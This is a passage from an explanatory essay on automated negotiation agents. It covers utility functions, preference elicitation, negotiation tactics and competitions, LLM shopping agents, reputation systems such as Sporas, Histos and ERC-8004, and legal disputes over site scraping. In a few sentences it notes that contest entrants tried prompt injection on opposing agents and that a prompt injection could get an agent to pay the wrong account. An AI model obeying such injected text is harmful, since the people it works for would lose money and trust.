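This formula is the agent's utility function. Here *x*₁ is what the offer proposes on the first issue, such as a price of £110. *V*₁ turns that into a score from 0 (the worst the principal would consider) to 1 (the best), and *w*₁ is the issue's weight. The weights add up to 1.

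Suppose a woman is buying a desk. She will pay between £100 and £200 and wait up to ten days, so £100 scores 1 and £200 scores 0, while same-day delivery scores 1 and ten days scores 0. She tells her agent that price has a weight of 0.7 and delivery 0.3. But she is working at the kitchen table and hates it, and her true weights are 0.4 and 0.6. Two sellers make offers:

| | Price | Delivery | Price score | Delivery score | Total, stated weights | Total, true weights |
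|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer A | £110 | 8 days | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Offer B | £150 | 1 day | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.74 |

The agent takes A, although B is worth far more to her. Its arithmetic is correct, and better bargaining would not have helped. The mistake is in her stated weights, which imply that she would pay about £4.30 for each day saved, while her true weights imply £15. Offer B costs £40 more and comes seven days sooner. Those seven days are worth £30 at the first rate and £105 at the second.

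More issues also mean many more possible offers. *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019) used a test problem with ten issues and ten options for each, which makes ten billion offers. The problem's utility functions were also non-linear, so an agent could not score each issue separately and add up the results. Real preferences can also be non-linear, as when the woman wants an assembly service only if the desk comes in pieces.

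### Rules under which lying does not pay

An agent that knows how much its user values each issue has a reason to hide this from the other side, because a seller who learns that a buyer would pay £15 a day for faster delivery will probably charge her that much. In the early 1990s Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin looked for negotiation rules that would make honesty each agent's best policy, so that designers would not have to put effort into deception.

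One of their examples is a telephone that auctions each call among three carriers, whose lowest acceptable prices are 18, 20 and 23 cents a minute. If the lowest bidder wins and receives what it bid, the 18-cent carrier will be tempted to bid 19. If the lowest bidder instead receives the second-lowest bid, 20 cents, its bid affects only whether it wins, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. The caller then pays 2 cents a minute more than the cheapest carrier would have accepted.

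Dividing up work is harder. Suppose two delivery agents have letters for houses on a road that makes an eight-mile loop. Each would have to drive the whole loop to deliver its own letters, but either could carry all the letters. If both are honest, they toss a coin to decide who drives, and each expects to drive four miles. Suppose instead that the first agent hides a letter for a house near the depot. It can claim that its other letters take only six miles to deliver, so making it drive eight would be unreasonable. The second agent then drives the loop, and the first makes a two-mile trip to deliver the hidden letter.

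Rosenschein and Zlotkin's remedy was to toss a weighted coin to decide which agent does all the declared work. The rules set the probability *p* that the first agent does it, choosing the value that maximises the product of the two agents' savings. With claimed distances of six and eight miles, the product is (6 − 8*p*) × 8*p*, which is largest when *p* is 3/8. The first agent, which lied, then drives eight miles with probability 3/8 and two miles otherwise, for an average of 4.25 miles, compared with four if it had been honest.

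This does not defeat every lie. An agent can claim to have a letter that doesn't exist, then write one if it has to hand it over. Rosenschein and Zlotkin proved that no such lie benefits the agent under the weighted coin if an extra job always adds at least as much cost to a small set of jobs as to any larger set containing those jobs. Sending faxes meets this condition when the only cost is connecting to each number, but delivering letters generally doesn't.

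Sierra and colleagues considered such rules unsuitable for competing companies, which don't want to disclose their preferences. In *Using similarity criteria to make issue trade-offs in automated negotiations*, Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (2002) accepted that rules could in theory reward honesty but expected them to be very burdensome when there are many issues. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation private, no voluntary scheme can in general guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

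Honesty between agents would not have been enough for the woman with the desk, because her agent would have truthfully reported a weight of 0.7.

### Concession and trade-off tactics

Sierra and colleagues assumed secrecy and worked on what an agent should offer next. They designed their model for a British Telecom process that produced price quotes for customers' networks. Up to six types of agent took part, representing departments such as sales, design and legal, as well as outside firms that checked customers' credit. Depending on the service, they bargained over price, timing, quality and the penalty for breaking the agreement.

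In a time-dependent tactic, the agent concedes as its deadline approaches. A buyer's price offer at time *t* is

offer = min + α(*t*) × (max − min), with α(*t*) = κ + (1 − κ)(*t*/*T*)¹ᐟᵝ

where *T* is the deadline, κ fixes the opening offer and β determines how early the agent gives way. Suppose the desk buyer's agent opens at £110, so κ is 0.1. With β = 0.2, it is still offering only £113 halfway to the deadline. With β = 5, it has already reached £188. Both arrive at £200 in the end. Negotiators call the first tactic "Boulware", after a General Electric executive known for refusing to budge, and the second "conceder". Kasbah's three price curves are special cases in which κ is 0 and β is 1, 1/2 or 1/3.

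Other tactics respond to circumstances. An agent can hold out longer when many others want to deal with it, or it can imitate its opponent. If a client raises its offer from £10 to £12, an imitative seller might drop from £25 to £23. An agent can also take a weighted average of several tactics and shift the weights as time runs out. It accepts an offer that scores at least as well as the one it was about to make.

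Sierra and colleagues proved that two agents with time-dependent tactics, the same deadline and overlapping price ranges will always reach an agreement. Two agents that imitate each other and have no time limit might never reach one.

A concession always makes the agent's own side worse off, and an agent that concedes on each issue separately can miss a deal that both sides would prefer. Faratin and colleagues therefore added a trade-off tactic, in which the agent keeps its own score constant and moves as close as it can to what the other side has requested:

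next offer = the *z* that maximises Sim(*z*, *y*), subject to *V*(*z*) = *V*(*x*)

Here *x* is the agent's last offer, *y* is the opponent's, and Sim measures how similar two offers are, giving more weight to issues that seem important to the opponent.

Suppose the agent has offered £120 for delivery in four days, and the seller wants £160 for delivery in two. With the woman's true weights, £150 for delivery in two days scores the same as the agent's last offer, because she pays £30 more but gets delivery two days sooner, and each day is worth £15 to her. The agent can propose this without leaving her worse off, and the seller is more likely to accept. With her stated weights, the agent would value the two days at less than £9 and would not make the offer. Incorrect weights therefore affect which deals the agent proposes as well as which it accepts.

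### Holidays and test problems

Two competitions let researchers compare such methods. In 2000 Michael Wellman's group at the University of Michigan launched the Trading Agent Competition with a game about booking holidays. Eight agents played at a time. Each had eight simulated clients and bought flights, hotel rooms and entertainment tickets for them in 28 simultaneous auctions. A complete trip earned 1,000 points, minus 100 for each day the travel dates differed from those the client wanted, plus bonuses for the better hotel and for entertainment. For example, if a client left a day early but got a hotel upgrade worth 90 and a ticket worth 120, the trip earned 1,110. An agent's score was the total for its clients' trips minus what it had spent.

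The auctions were difficult because the purchases depended on each other. A hotel room for Tuesday is useless without a flight that arrives by then. The first winner, ATTac-2000 from AT&T Labs, repeatedly calculated the best set of trips at current prices and put off most purchases until late in the game. The next year livingagents took the top score with nearly the opposite strategy. It planned every trip at the start using average prices from earlier games, bought the flights immediately and bid very high for the rooms. All the winning bidders for a hotel paid the same price, set by the lowest winning bid, so high bids were cheap as long as few agents made them, but room prices would have risen sharply if every agent had used this strategy.

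The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), which began in 2010, was closer to ordinary bargaining. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) describes each problem as a set of issues, the options for each issue and a utility function for each agent. An agent's utility function stays fixed, and the other agents cannot see it. The agents exchange offers until they agree or run out of time. Every agent negotiates with every other, and organisers traditionally ranked them by their average utility.

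The 2010 winner, Agent K, estimated from its opponent's offers how good a deal it could expect and lowered its demands towards that level. HardHeaded, which won in 2011, conceded very little until shortly before the deadline. Among offers about equally good for its own side, it chose those its opponent seemed to like, judging by the demands the opponent kept repeating. This way of choosing offers is close to the trade-off tactic. *A Contextual Combinatorial Bandit Approach to Negotiation* (2024) reports that most entrants, including the winners, have relied on hand-written rules.

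In the early contests of both competitions, the organisers gave each agent its client's exact preferences. This was a reasonable way to isolate skill at trading, and it made the scores easy to compare. But it meant that an agent could win without being any good at finding out what a person wanted.

### When the organisers withheld preferences

In 2019, ANAC stopped giving agents a utility function. Instead, an agent received a list of some possible offers, ranked from worst to best, and had to estimate the rest. The winner, AgentGG, gave higher scores to options that appeared in higher-ranked offers. If the desk buyer's favourite offers all had delivery within two days but varied widely in price, AgentGG would infer that fast delivery was important to her. *Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues* (2020) used AgentGG and two other entrants as "teachers" for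 an agent that learned to negotiate with uncertain preferences.

In 2020 an agent could also ask its user to place another offer in the ranking, but the organisers deducted a penalty from the agent's score for each question. Agents now had to decide whether an answer was worth the penalty.

These contests showed that agents could negotiate with incomplete information about their principals' preferences, and that fairly crude estimates could win. They don't show how much a principal would lose because of the missing information, since the rankings only compare agents that all had the same handicap. The users were also simulated. A program with a hidden utility function ranks offers consistently and doesn't get bored, so in this respect the agents had an easier task than they would with a person.

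### Bargaining with people

In *Can Automated Agents Proficiently Negotiate With Humans?* (2010), Lin and Kraus reviewed seven agents that researchers had tested against human negotiators, and several did well. QOAgent, which Lin had helped to build, inferred which of a few possible types its opponent was and chose its offers cautiously. It reached more agreements and got better results for itself than the people it faced. The two sides' combined scores were also higher than when people bargained with each other.

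Other results were mixed. AutONA, which bargained over price and quantity, did worse than people at first and only about as well after its designers adjusted it. An agent by Catholijn Jonker and colleagues estimated its opponent's preferences from past offers. When two such agents negotiated, the buyer usually did better than human buyers did against human sellers. Human buyers did somewhat better still against the agent, apparently because they pushed it into larger concessions.

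Lin and Kraus found no single feature that explained success. None of the seven agents used an equilibrium strategy, the plan that game theory recommends when both sides are perfectly rational. In experiments, a different agent that did use one kept repeating the same offer. People became frustrated, and the talks often ended without a deal.

The evidence for these agents' bargaining skill is fairly good, although some studies were small or covered only one game. There is much less evidence of how well they could represent people, because the agents mostly worked from preferences that someone had already put into numbers, and nearly all used structured messages instead of free conversation.

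### The price of a question

Agents that negotiated for real people were still rare in 2017. In *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?*, Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) said that more work was needed before an agent could handle even a phone contract renewal. One of the main obstacles was preference elicitation, or finding out what a user wants. A 2001 review had already raised this problem, but Baarslag and colleagues considered it still mostly unaddressed.

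In the desk example, a few good questions can tell the agent a lot about the woman's weights, even if she doesn't know them herself. If she says that she prefers B to A, the agent learns that her weight on price is below 0.64, the point at which the two offers score equally. Each well-chosen comparison after that can halve the remaining range, so three more could leave a range only 0.08 wide.

Asking four questions is fine for one weight, but a problem with ten issues and ten options for each has nine independent weights. Each issue also has eight options between the best and the worst that need their own scores, which makes 89 unknown numbers in total. At four questions each, the agent would have to ask more than 350. It could skip many of them by assuming, for example, that every extra day of waiting is equally bad, but that assumption might be wrong. Baarslag and colleagues warn that users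 are often unwilling to answer at length and grow tired of it.

They recommend asking during the negotiation, when the agent knows which answers would affect its decision. The agent can calculate the value of a question before asking it. Suppose it thinks the woman's weights are equally likely to be 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.4 and 0.6. If it doesn't ask, its best choice is B, with an average score of 0.68. If it asks and she answers correctly, it will take A in the first case and B in the second, for an average of 0.715. Asking therefore raises the average score by 0.035, and the agent should skip the question if the bother of interrupting her outweighs that gain. If only one seller remains, the question is worth almost nothing.

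This calculation assumes that people have stable preferences and can report them. Baarslag and colleagues doubt both. People may reverse a choice when someone describes the same outcome as a loss instead of a gain. They care whether the other side listened to them or made them lose face, which a score for price and delivery leaves out. Their preferences also change over weeks or months, so an agent with a long-term job may be acting on preferences its principal no longer has.

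### Language models in a simulated market

In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market to test how well language-model agents buy and sell. In the larger version, 100 assistants each represented a customer and 300 other agents represented businesses. An assistant received a request, such as a particular dish at a restaurant with live music, then searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received proposals and paid for one.

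The scoring was simpler than a weighted utility function:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The researchers set each customer's value at twice the average price of the items. If the average meal costs $11, a customer who pays $10 for one that meets every requirement gains $12. A customer who pays $10 but doesn't get the live music they required loses $10.

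When the software gave assistants the three businesses that best matched the request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. With an ordinary search, the leading models did worse, but still better than simply choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes.

When the researchers raised the number of search results from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

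The assistants also tended to accept the first proposal they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never choosing the third. An agent that stops at the first acceptable offer doesn't need a utility function to compare offers. Accepting the first proposal is harmless if the proposals are equally good, but it gives businesses more reason to reply quickly than to offer a better price.

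The numbers are for models from 2025, and newer ones may search more carefully. A more lasting limitation for the question of delegation is that each assistant received its customer's complete request, along with the average price. The experiment therefore tested how well agents carried out known wishes, but not whether they could discover them.

### A contest between prompts

The International AI Negotiation Competition, which MIT researchers ran in 2025, had the same gap. Entrants wrote instructions for a language model, and the organisers supplied the scenarios and each side's goals. *Think AI Lacks the Humanity to Negotiate*, a blog post from the negotiation consultancy Vantage Partners, reports that more than 200 agents met in thousands of round-robin matches.

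The researchers, including Michelle Vaccaro and Jared Curhan, found that warm agents tended to do better on every main measure, while dominant agents were especially good at winning a larger share of a deal. These results suggest that an agent's manner can affect bargaining, although instructions to be aggressive made no clear difference in Project Deal. But entrants wrote their own instructions, and those who wrote warm ones may also have written better instructions in other ways. Some entrants also tried prompt injection on their opponents.

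According to *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (2026), ANAC tested its agents against people in 2025 and planned to add language models to its human-agent contest in 2026, with deception as one of the topics.

### Easier to say, harder to check

Natural language has made it easier for people to express their preferences. The woman can say that she wants a cheap desk, fairly soon, because her back hurts, and a language model can take her back pain into account even though no form would have had a box for it. But to choose between A and B, the model still has to decide whether a day is worth £4.30 or £15 to her. It may do so without stating a figure, and it may use a different one for the next pair of offers. With the older method, she could at least have seen the 0.7 and questioned it.

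Neither Magentic Marketplace nor the MIT competition measured this kind of error. The closest evidence is from Anthropic's Project Swap, where agents predicted people's taste in books only somewhat better than chance after a short conversation. Such mistakes can be hard to notice when the agent then bargains fluently.

A language model could also improve elicitation if its builders combined it with the older methods. Software could work out which comparison would affect the decision most, and the model could put it to the woman as a question, such as whether she would pay £40 more to have the desk a week sooner. She can answer that without knowing what a weight is. She might also reply that it depends on whether the desk comes before Monday, which would show that the agent's scoring of delivery times was wrong.

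## Sporas and Histos: reputation as a ground for trust

An agent can know exactly what its principal wants, bargain well and still close a deal with someone who never turns up. Kasbah's designers expected this problem in the market they planned for the whole of MIT, which would lack the kind of desk that the 1996 symposium had to complete such deals. Chavez and colleagues therefore proposed a "Better Business Bureau" where users could report untrustworthy people. Owners could then set a minimum level of trust, and their agents would not negotiate with the agents of anyone below it. Moukas and colleagues also wanted agents to consider ratings when setting a price. These ratings described owners rather than agents because only a person could break a deal.

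### Sporas: one score per user

Giorgos Zacharia, Moukas and Maes introduced two rating mechanisms, Sporas and Histos, in 1999. *Trust Management Through Reputation Mechanisms* (Zacharia and Maes, 2000) starts from the weaknesses of early auction sites. eBay added up positive and negative ratings, so the score of a seller who cheated one buyer in five could rise indefinitely. Other sites averaged all of a user's ratings, which gave users who started badly a reason to register again under a new name.

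In Sporas, everyone starts at 0 and can rise to 3,000. After each deal, the score changes as follows:

new *R* = *R* + (1/*θ*) × Φ(*R*) × *R*ᵣ × (*W* − *R*/3000)

*R* is the user's score and *R*ᵣ is the rater's. *W* is the rating, from 0.1 for terrible to 1 for perfect. *R*/3000 is the rating the current score predicts, so the score rises only when a rating is higher than predicted. *θ* is roughly the number of recent ratings that count. Φ(*R*) = 1 − 1/(1 + e^(−(*R* − 3000)/*σ*)) slows changes for users with very high scores. With *σ* at 330, Φ stays above 0.9 until a score reaches about 2,250 and falls to 0.5 at the maximum of 3,000.

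With *θ* = 10, some typical changes are:

| Seller's score | Rating | Rater's score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,000 | +200 |
| 200 | 1 | 2,000 | +187 |
| 2,400 | 1 | 2,000 | +34 |
| 2,400 | 0.1 | 2,000 | −120 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Ten perfect ratings from buyers with scores of 2,000 raise a new seller's score to just under 1,500. Praise from a brand-new account doesn't raise a score at all, which discourages people from creating accounts to praise themselves. Taken literally, the rule would also stop a new market from getting started, because everyone would be at 0 and no rating could raise anyone's score. In their first simulation, Zacharia and Maes started users at 300.

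Because the worst rating is 0.1, a user who has received any rating from someone with a score stays above 0 and would lose points by starting again as a newcomer. Sporas also calculates a "reputation deviation", which is high for newcomers and shrinks as ratings confirm the score. Zacharia and Maes admit that a known cheat, with a low score and a low deviation, might still be tempted to return as an unknown. They consider the harsh treatment of newcomers Sporas's main limitation, but think it is necessary if people are to stay anonymous.

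### Histos: a score that depends on who is asking

Histos treats each rating as a link from one person to another and looks for chains of links from the buyer to the seller. If the buyer has rated the seller, Histos uses that rating. Otherwise it averages the ratings from people the buyer has dealt with, giving more weight to the people the buyer rated highly.

Suppose a buyer has rated Ann 0.9 and Ben 0.6. Ann gave the seller 0.5, and Ben gave the seller 0.9. For this buyer, the seller's score is

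3000 × (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 1,980

A buyer who had rated Ann 0.6 and Ben 0.9 would see a score of 2,220 for the same seller. Histos handles longer chains the same way, one link at a time, up to a maximum length. If there is no chain, it uses Sporas instead.

Zacharia and Maes tested the mechanisms on simulated traders. In one test, 100 users dealt with each other at random. After about 16 ratings each, the typical error was around 300 points, although one user whose true level was 327 still had a score of 692. In another, a user performed at a level of 2,400 for a third of the time and then dropped to 900. Sporas adjusted in fewer than 20 ratings. A plain average of all ratings would still have been about 1,400 at the end. (Zacharia and Maes put it at 1,800, which doesn't fit their own figures.)

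They also simulated two friends, with true levels of 900 and 600, who gave each other a perfect rating in every other deal. Simple averaging raised their scores to 1,921 and 1,781, but Histos scored them at 960 and 619 for someone who had never dealt with them.

These are good results against simple kinds of cheating, but no simulated user adapted its behavior to the formula. Zacharia and Maes also ran Sporas on the ratings of 7,269 eBay users. As intended, users with recent complaints scored lower than users with as many old ones. But they compared the Sporas scores with each user's average rating, so the test doesn't show whether Sporas was better at predicting the next deal.

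### Starting again under a new name

Friedman and Resnick proved in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (1999, final version 2001) that some distrust of newcomers is unavoidable when new names are free. In their model, players meet in random pairs and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the other loses 1. In every round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players.

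If players must keep their names, the others can punish a cheat in the next round, and almost everyone cooperates. If names are free, the cheat simply returns as a newcomer. Veterans can deter this by cheating newcomers often enough to make a new name costly. In a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, the average gain per round is then about

1 − α/(2 − α)

Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium does noticeably better, at least when fewer than 30% of players leave each round. If 10% leave, the loss is about 5%, and honest newcomers bear most of it.

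An entry fee could replace this bad treatment, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may exclude an honest person with less money. Friedman and Resnick preferred an intermediary that gives each person one permanent name per market without learning the name. They compared the method to a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The intermediary checks who sent the envelope and signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the name inside. Cheats can then no longer escape a bad record by changing names, but the intermediary must be able to tell one person from another.

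### One person with many names

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, showed how hard it is without a central authority to prevent a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. Two strangers on a network can prove directly that they are separate only by doing something that one of them could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. Someone with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest user can therefore pass as ten people, or as any number if the puzzles arrive one after another.

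Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem. If three members can admit a fourth, an attacker who gets three false identities accepted can use them to admit thousands more.

Histos is less exposed because its chains start from the buyer's own ratings, but fake accounts could still distort its results. Suppose Ann, a buyer, has one good deal with a swindler and rates him 1. He can create fifty accounts, rate them all 1 and have them all praise the same dishonest seller. Histos uses only the most recent ratings of each user, so if it follows chains of that length, the fifty accounts could push every honest opinion out of the calculation.

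### How people rated each other on eBay

People can make ratings less informative even without using false names. In *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions* (2002), Resnick and Zeckhauser examined 36,233 eBay sales from early 1999. Buyers rated the seller in just over half of them, and 99.1% of those ratings were positive.

Politeness probably explains some of this, and fear of retaliation may explain more. When both sides left a rating, the seller's was positive in 99.8% of cases where the buyer's was positive, but in only 39% where the buyer's was neutral or negative. Not all of this is retaliation, because a missing parcel can annoy both sides. Early praise may also discourage complaints. Buyers complained in 0.07% of sales where a satisfied seller rated first, compared with 0.81% where the buyer rated first. This comparison overstates the difference, because only the first group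 includes buyers who left no rating. Sellers who rate promptly may also serve buyers better in other ways.

The ratings still had some predictive value. In Resnick and Zeckhauser's statistical model, a seller with no record had a 1.91% chance of a neutral or negative rating on the next sale. With 100 positive ratings the chance was 0.18%, and with 100 positive ratings and three complaints it was 0.53%. eBay's headline score was the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones, so the first of these experienced sellers would score 100 and the second 97, though the second was about three times as risky. The model can predict only the problems that buyers reported, and some unhappy buyers probably didn't report theirs.

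### TRAVOS: judging the advisers

Later researchers had agents check whether other people's ratings had been reliable. Luke Teacy and colleagues at the University of Southampton published one such system, TRAVOS, in 2006. A TRAVOS agent first counts its own deals with a seller. After *m* good deals and *n* bad ones, it estimates the chance that the next deal will be good as (*m* + 1)/(*m* + *n* + 2). With two good deals and one bad, the estimate is 3/5, or 60%.

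Three deals are not much evidence, so the agent asks others. If an adviser reports 18 good deals and two bad ones, adding them to the agent's own gives 21/25, or 84%. TRAVOS first checks how the agent's own deals turned out after similar reports from that adviser. If sellers the adviser praised have often let the agent down, TRAVOS reduces the adviser's figures so that they have little effect.

This can work even when most advisers lie, as long as the agent has enough experience of their advice to identify the liars. Advisers without a record have little influence, which also limits the damage from false identities. But the basic model assumes that a seller's behaviour stays the same, and it gives old deals as much weight as recent ones. It would also be slow to detect an adviser who had been honest a hundred times to build trust for one profitable lie.

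### ERC-8004: a public register of agents

Language-model agents that hire and pay each other have the same need to judge strangers, and Tomašev and colleagues include reputation in their framework for delegation. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a standard for registering and rating agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. According to Singh (2026), its authors came from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase, and they proposed it in August 2025. The first registries opened on Ethereum in January 2026. The standard has three parts:

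- The identity registry gives each agent a permanent number, in the form of a token that its owner can sell, and a link to a file describing its services.
- The reputation registry stores clients' ratings. Each has a number and optional labels for what it measures, and can link to evidence such as proof of payment. An agent's owner and operators cannot rate it.
- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by someone who repeats the job and has money at stake.

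A company's agent that needs a contract translated could look up translation agents, compare their ratings, pay one and then post a rating for it. The standard does not cover the payment.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found more than 170,000 registered agents. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description and at least one working service. They found no validation registry in use on any of the three blockchains.

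The ratings were worse. They could not be compared because the labels let one client rate an agent's uptime and another its success rate. Few included evidence that a deal had taken place. Posting a rating typically cost 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base, so a thousand false ratings on Base would cost about $2.70. Owners can easily evade the ban on rating their own agents by using another account.

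Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as coordinated false identities. Removing those reviewers would leave 16% of the rated agents on Ethereum and 87% on Base with no ratings. The flags are inferences from patterns of behaviour, and the data cover only the first few months. Even so, a buyer on Base could hardly rely on the ratings as they stood.

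Sporas gave no weight to praise from a new account, but an ERC-8004 rating counts in full unless the person or program using it filters it out. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that, on all three blockchains, a single top rating would lift the typical rated agent above a trust threshold of 90. It proposes using networks of trust to limit the influence of false identities, an idea close to Histos. It also warns that a score does not limit how much money a buying agent may risk by relying on it.

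### When the model behind the name changes

A Kasbah rating described a person, and people's honesty usually changes slowly. But the owner of a language-model agent can replace its model overnight, and the company that supplies the model may update it without consulting the owner. Under ERC-8004, the agent keeps its number and ratings after either change. In an online discussion of ERC-8004, one participant asked whether there was any way to ensure that agents behave consistently.

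The agent also keeps its ratings if its owner sells the token. Friedman and Resnick mention work by Steven Tadelis in which skilled traders sell their names to less skilled ones. Such sales make a good reputation weaker evidence of skill, though not worthless.

Suppose the seller with a score of 2,400 in the Sporas example is an agent that switches to a new model and then earns ratings of only 0.3. After ten more deals with buyers whose scores are 2,000, its score is still about 1,700, although ratings of 0.3 correspond to a score of 900. A person selling cameras would have disappointed ten buyers by then, but an agent might serve thousands of customers before ten of them had posted a rating.

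*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an agent's identity include its operator, its model or software version, and evidence of its past behaviour. A buyer could then see whether most of the agent's good ratings were for an earlier version. But if every version started from zero, honest operators would be distrusted as newcomers after each update, and some might delay a security fix or fail to declare it. It would probably be better to keep the score but mark it as less certain after an update, for example by raising Sporas's reputation deviation.

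Many agents also run on the same model and share its faults. Ratings of existing agents are therefore some evidence about a new one with the same model, but hiring several agents to check each other is less useful. Suppose a buyer asks three well-rated agents to examine an invoice, and each misses 5% of forgeries. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss one forgery in 8,000. If they share a model and miss the same forgeries, all three will miss one in 20. Douceur worried about a single attacker defeating this kind of check by posing as three parties, but three honest operators could defeat it by accident. A buyer's agent with the same model might also miss the forgery, and would then give all three a good rating.

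Ratings from ordinary deals are also poor evidence of how an agent will respond to an attack. A prompt injection that gets one agent to pay the wrong account may well work on others built on the same model, even if thousands of customers have rated them highly.

A reputation can still influence the operator, who loses business when ratings fall and can respond by choosing a better model or testing updates more carefully. This works only if the operator can't easily register again under another name, so someone still has to check who the operators are.

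## From BargainFinder to Amazon v. Perplexity: sites that refuse a user's agent

Reputation systems help an agent choose a shop, but the shop can also refuse the agent. A customer may visit a shop's website, read the prices and buy something. It is less clear whether a program may do this for her. She can authorize the program to act for her, but the shop owns the computers it would use and may have meant to admit only her.

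### Price comparison and the first blocks

In 1995 Andersen Consulting put BargainFinder on the web as an experiment. A user entered an album and its artist, and the agent looked up the price at several online CD shops and listed the results. Some shops soon blocked it. *A Scalable Comparison-Shopping Agent for the World-Wide Web* (Doorenbos, Etzioni and Weld, 1997) reports an informal test in which BargainFinder tried eight shops. Three blocked it and three gave it prices. It found nothing at the other two, although the researchers could find products there by hand, so its code for those shops may have been faulty or out of date.

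The usual explanation for the blocks is that the shops did not want to compete on price alone. A bare list of prices leaves out the reviews and recommendations a shop has paid for, and it sends customers to any rival that is a dollar cheaper. This motive can't have applied to every seller, since a cheap shop gains customers from a comparison, and many sellers of computer products seem to have cooperated with a similar agent.

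BargainFinder was also easy to block, because its requests came from Andersen's computers. It apparently respected robots.txt too, a file in which a website lists the pages that automated programs should leave alone. Compliance is voluntary. In *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.*, Judge Whyte (2000) quotes a 1997 email in which the co-founder of another comparison service recalled that BargainFinder had been careful to check the file on every site and stop if asked.

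BargainFinder needed code written by hand for each shop. ShopBot, which Doorenbos and colleagues built at the University of Washington, needed only the address of a shop's home page. It looked for a search form and entered a nonsense product name to see what a "not found" page looked like. Then it searched for popular products, removed the header and footer shared by every results page, and looked in the rest for a repeated layout with prices and product details. This took 5 to 15 minutes per shop, and ShopBot had to do it again only if the shop changed its design. It worked at all ten software shops that an independent person picked, although it needed help finding the search form at one of them.

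In a small test, seven people new to online shopping looked for the best prices on four programs. The three who used ShopBot took about 13 minutes on average. Two who had only web search took almost an hour, and two who also had the addresses of twelve shops took nearly two hours, perhaps because they checked the shops one by one. ShopBot's users found Netscape Navigator for $30.71, compared with averages of $38.21 and $40.95 in the other groups. But one person with the list of addresses found Quicken for less, at a shop that ShopBot didn't cover. The groups were too small to show much about prices, but the difference in time is hard to dismiss.

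Etzioni and Weld helped found Netbot, whose shopping agent, Jango, at first sent its requests from each user's own computer. The requests looked like visits from ordinary customers, so shops could not easily block them. The search company Excite bought Netbot in 1997 and moved Jango to its own servers. Where an agent's requests came from later mattered in court.

### eBay and 100,000 requests a day

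Bidder's Edge, a company with 22 employees, let buyers search more than 100 auction sites at once. It copied the sites' listings into its own database, and about 69% of the items came from eBay. In April 1999 eBay allowed this for 90 days while the two companies negotiated a licence. eBay wanted Bidder's Edge to query its site only when a user searched, but Bidder's Edge wanted to copy the listings continually so that its searches would be faster and it could tell users about new bids.

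The talks failed, and Bidder's Edge stopped when eBay asked it to. It resumed in November after learning that other comparison sites were listing eBay's auctions. eBay blocked 169 internet addresses, and Bidder's Edge evaded the blocks by sending its requests through other organisations' computers.

Both sides agreed that Bidder's Edge made about 100,000 requests a day. eBay put this at up to 1.53% of all the requests it received, and Bidder's Edge put it at no more than 1.11%. eBay could not link the requests to any slowdown or lost customer, partly because, it said, Bidder's Edge had erased its server logs.

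eBay sued on nine grounds. Whyte granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order until trial, on the ground of trespass to chattels, an old legal claim about interference with someone's movable property. eBay had to show that Bidder's Edge had intentionally used its computers without permission and had caused damage by doing so. Bidder's Edge argued that the website was open to the public. Whyte replied that the servers were private property, that eBay admitted the public on conditions, and that repeated automated queries went beyond them.

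Damage was harder to show. eBay compared the requests to 100,000 robots entering a competitor's store every day to check prices. Whyte rejected the comparison because the robots would make up less than 2% of the store's customers and nobody would see them. But he reasoned that even a small use deprived eBay of some of its capacity, and that refusing to stop Bidder's Edge would encourage others. One of eBay's experts asked what would happen if 30 or 40 companies did the same. If 40 companies each matched eBay's highest estimate for Bidder's Edge, their requests would equal about 61% of eBay's traffic at the time.

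The injunction of 24 May 2000 barred Bidder's Edge from copying any part of the auction database by automated means without written permission, but the company could still collect the information by hand. It appealed, but in early 2001 it closed its site and settled, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

Bidder's Edge had anticipated the legal risk. In the 1997 emails, someone had distinguished customers who use a tool to check a site from a single company that checks it repeatedly and distributes the results for profit. Whyte did not have to decide whether a customer's own tool would have been lawful.

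### Why trespass became a weaker weapon

Two months before Whyte's decision, another federal court in California had dismissed Ticketmaster's trespass claim against Tickets.com because it thought copyright law displaced it. The California Supreme Court narrowed the trespass theory further in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). A former Intel employee had sent six critical emails to thousands of the company's staff. The court held that electronic messages are not a trespass if they neither damage a computer nor impair its working, even when the owner has objected to them. After this ruling, a website had to show actual or threatened impairment, not just a small loss of capacity. An agent that opens a few dozen pages for one customer would rarely cause such impairment.

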